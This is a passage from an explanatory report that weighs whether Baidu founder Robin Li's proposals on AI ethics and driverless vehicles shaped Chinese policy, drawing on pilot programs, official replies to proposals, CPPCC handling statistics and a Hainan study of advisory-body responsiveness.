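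Li's 2019 ethics proposal is a weaker case. In September 2021 a national expert committee published ethical norms for AI, which include protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable. The committee said it based the norms on the 2017 AI plan and an earlier set of governance principles. The plan came two years before Li's proposal, so the government had reason to write such norms without his proposal. But the committee consulted others while drafting, so Baidu could have had some influence.

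Li's 2022 proposal on driverless vehicles has the clearest trail. He made two main requests, and they fared differently.

The transport ministry set out 14 pilot tasks for unmanned driving in 2022, and by October 2023 companies were testing commercial services in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, according to Luo's *Pilot programs put more driverless vehicles on the road* (2023). Baidu's main operating company is a participant in a later project in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, which is on the ministry's second list of pilots. But the policy was under way before Li's proposal. Beijing had issued rules for road tests in 2017 and created a special policy zone for driverless vehicles in 2021.

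Revising the law took longer. The industry and public security ministries apparently wanted evidence from the road first, since they wrote in a draft notice on road-access pilots that experience from the pilots would support changes to laws and standards. In March 2025, three years after Li's proposal, Feng Xingya, chairman of the carmaker GAC, was still asking the NPC to add a definition of a "machine driver" to the road traffic safety law, according to the trade magazine *Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2025).

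A ministry's written reply to Li might show whether his proposal had changed anything, but none has turned up. Two replies from city governments suggest what one might contain. In 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市十六届人大一次会议第0159号建议的答复意见*, Beijing's economy and information technology bureau answered a city deputy who had asked for better self-driving rules. It said it had studied the suggestion with the police and the internet regulator, then described what Beijing had done since 2017. In 汕头市工业和信息化局's *关于市政协十四届五次会议第20260029号提案的答复* (2026), the industry bureau in Shantou, a city in Guangdong, praised a proposal on AI and said the city had already made AI a priority. Replies like these show that officials read a proposal and found it compatible with their plans, but to show influence, a reply would have to identify something they did differently because of it.

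Official completion rates don't help much either, because a proposal can count as handled when it has received only a written reply. The CPPCC registered 5,061 of the 5,992 proposals it received in 2025 and reported handling 99.9 per cent of those it registered, according to CGTN's *CPPCC handled 99.9% of 5,061 registered proposals in 2025* (2026).

*Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences* provides some better evidence from Hainan, examining proposals to the provincial advisory body and government departments' replies. It concludes that members can use their expertise to draw attention to neglected issues, and that who they are matters little unless they belong to the body's leadership. If the same is true nationally, a detailed proposal on a problem officials had overlooked would have a better chance than a famous founder's call for more support for AI.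 But the study measures how departments respond, not whether policy changes, and AI policy was already a priority for the national leadership.
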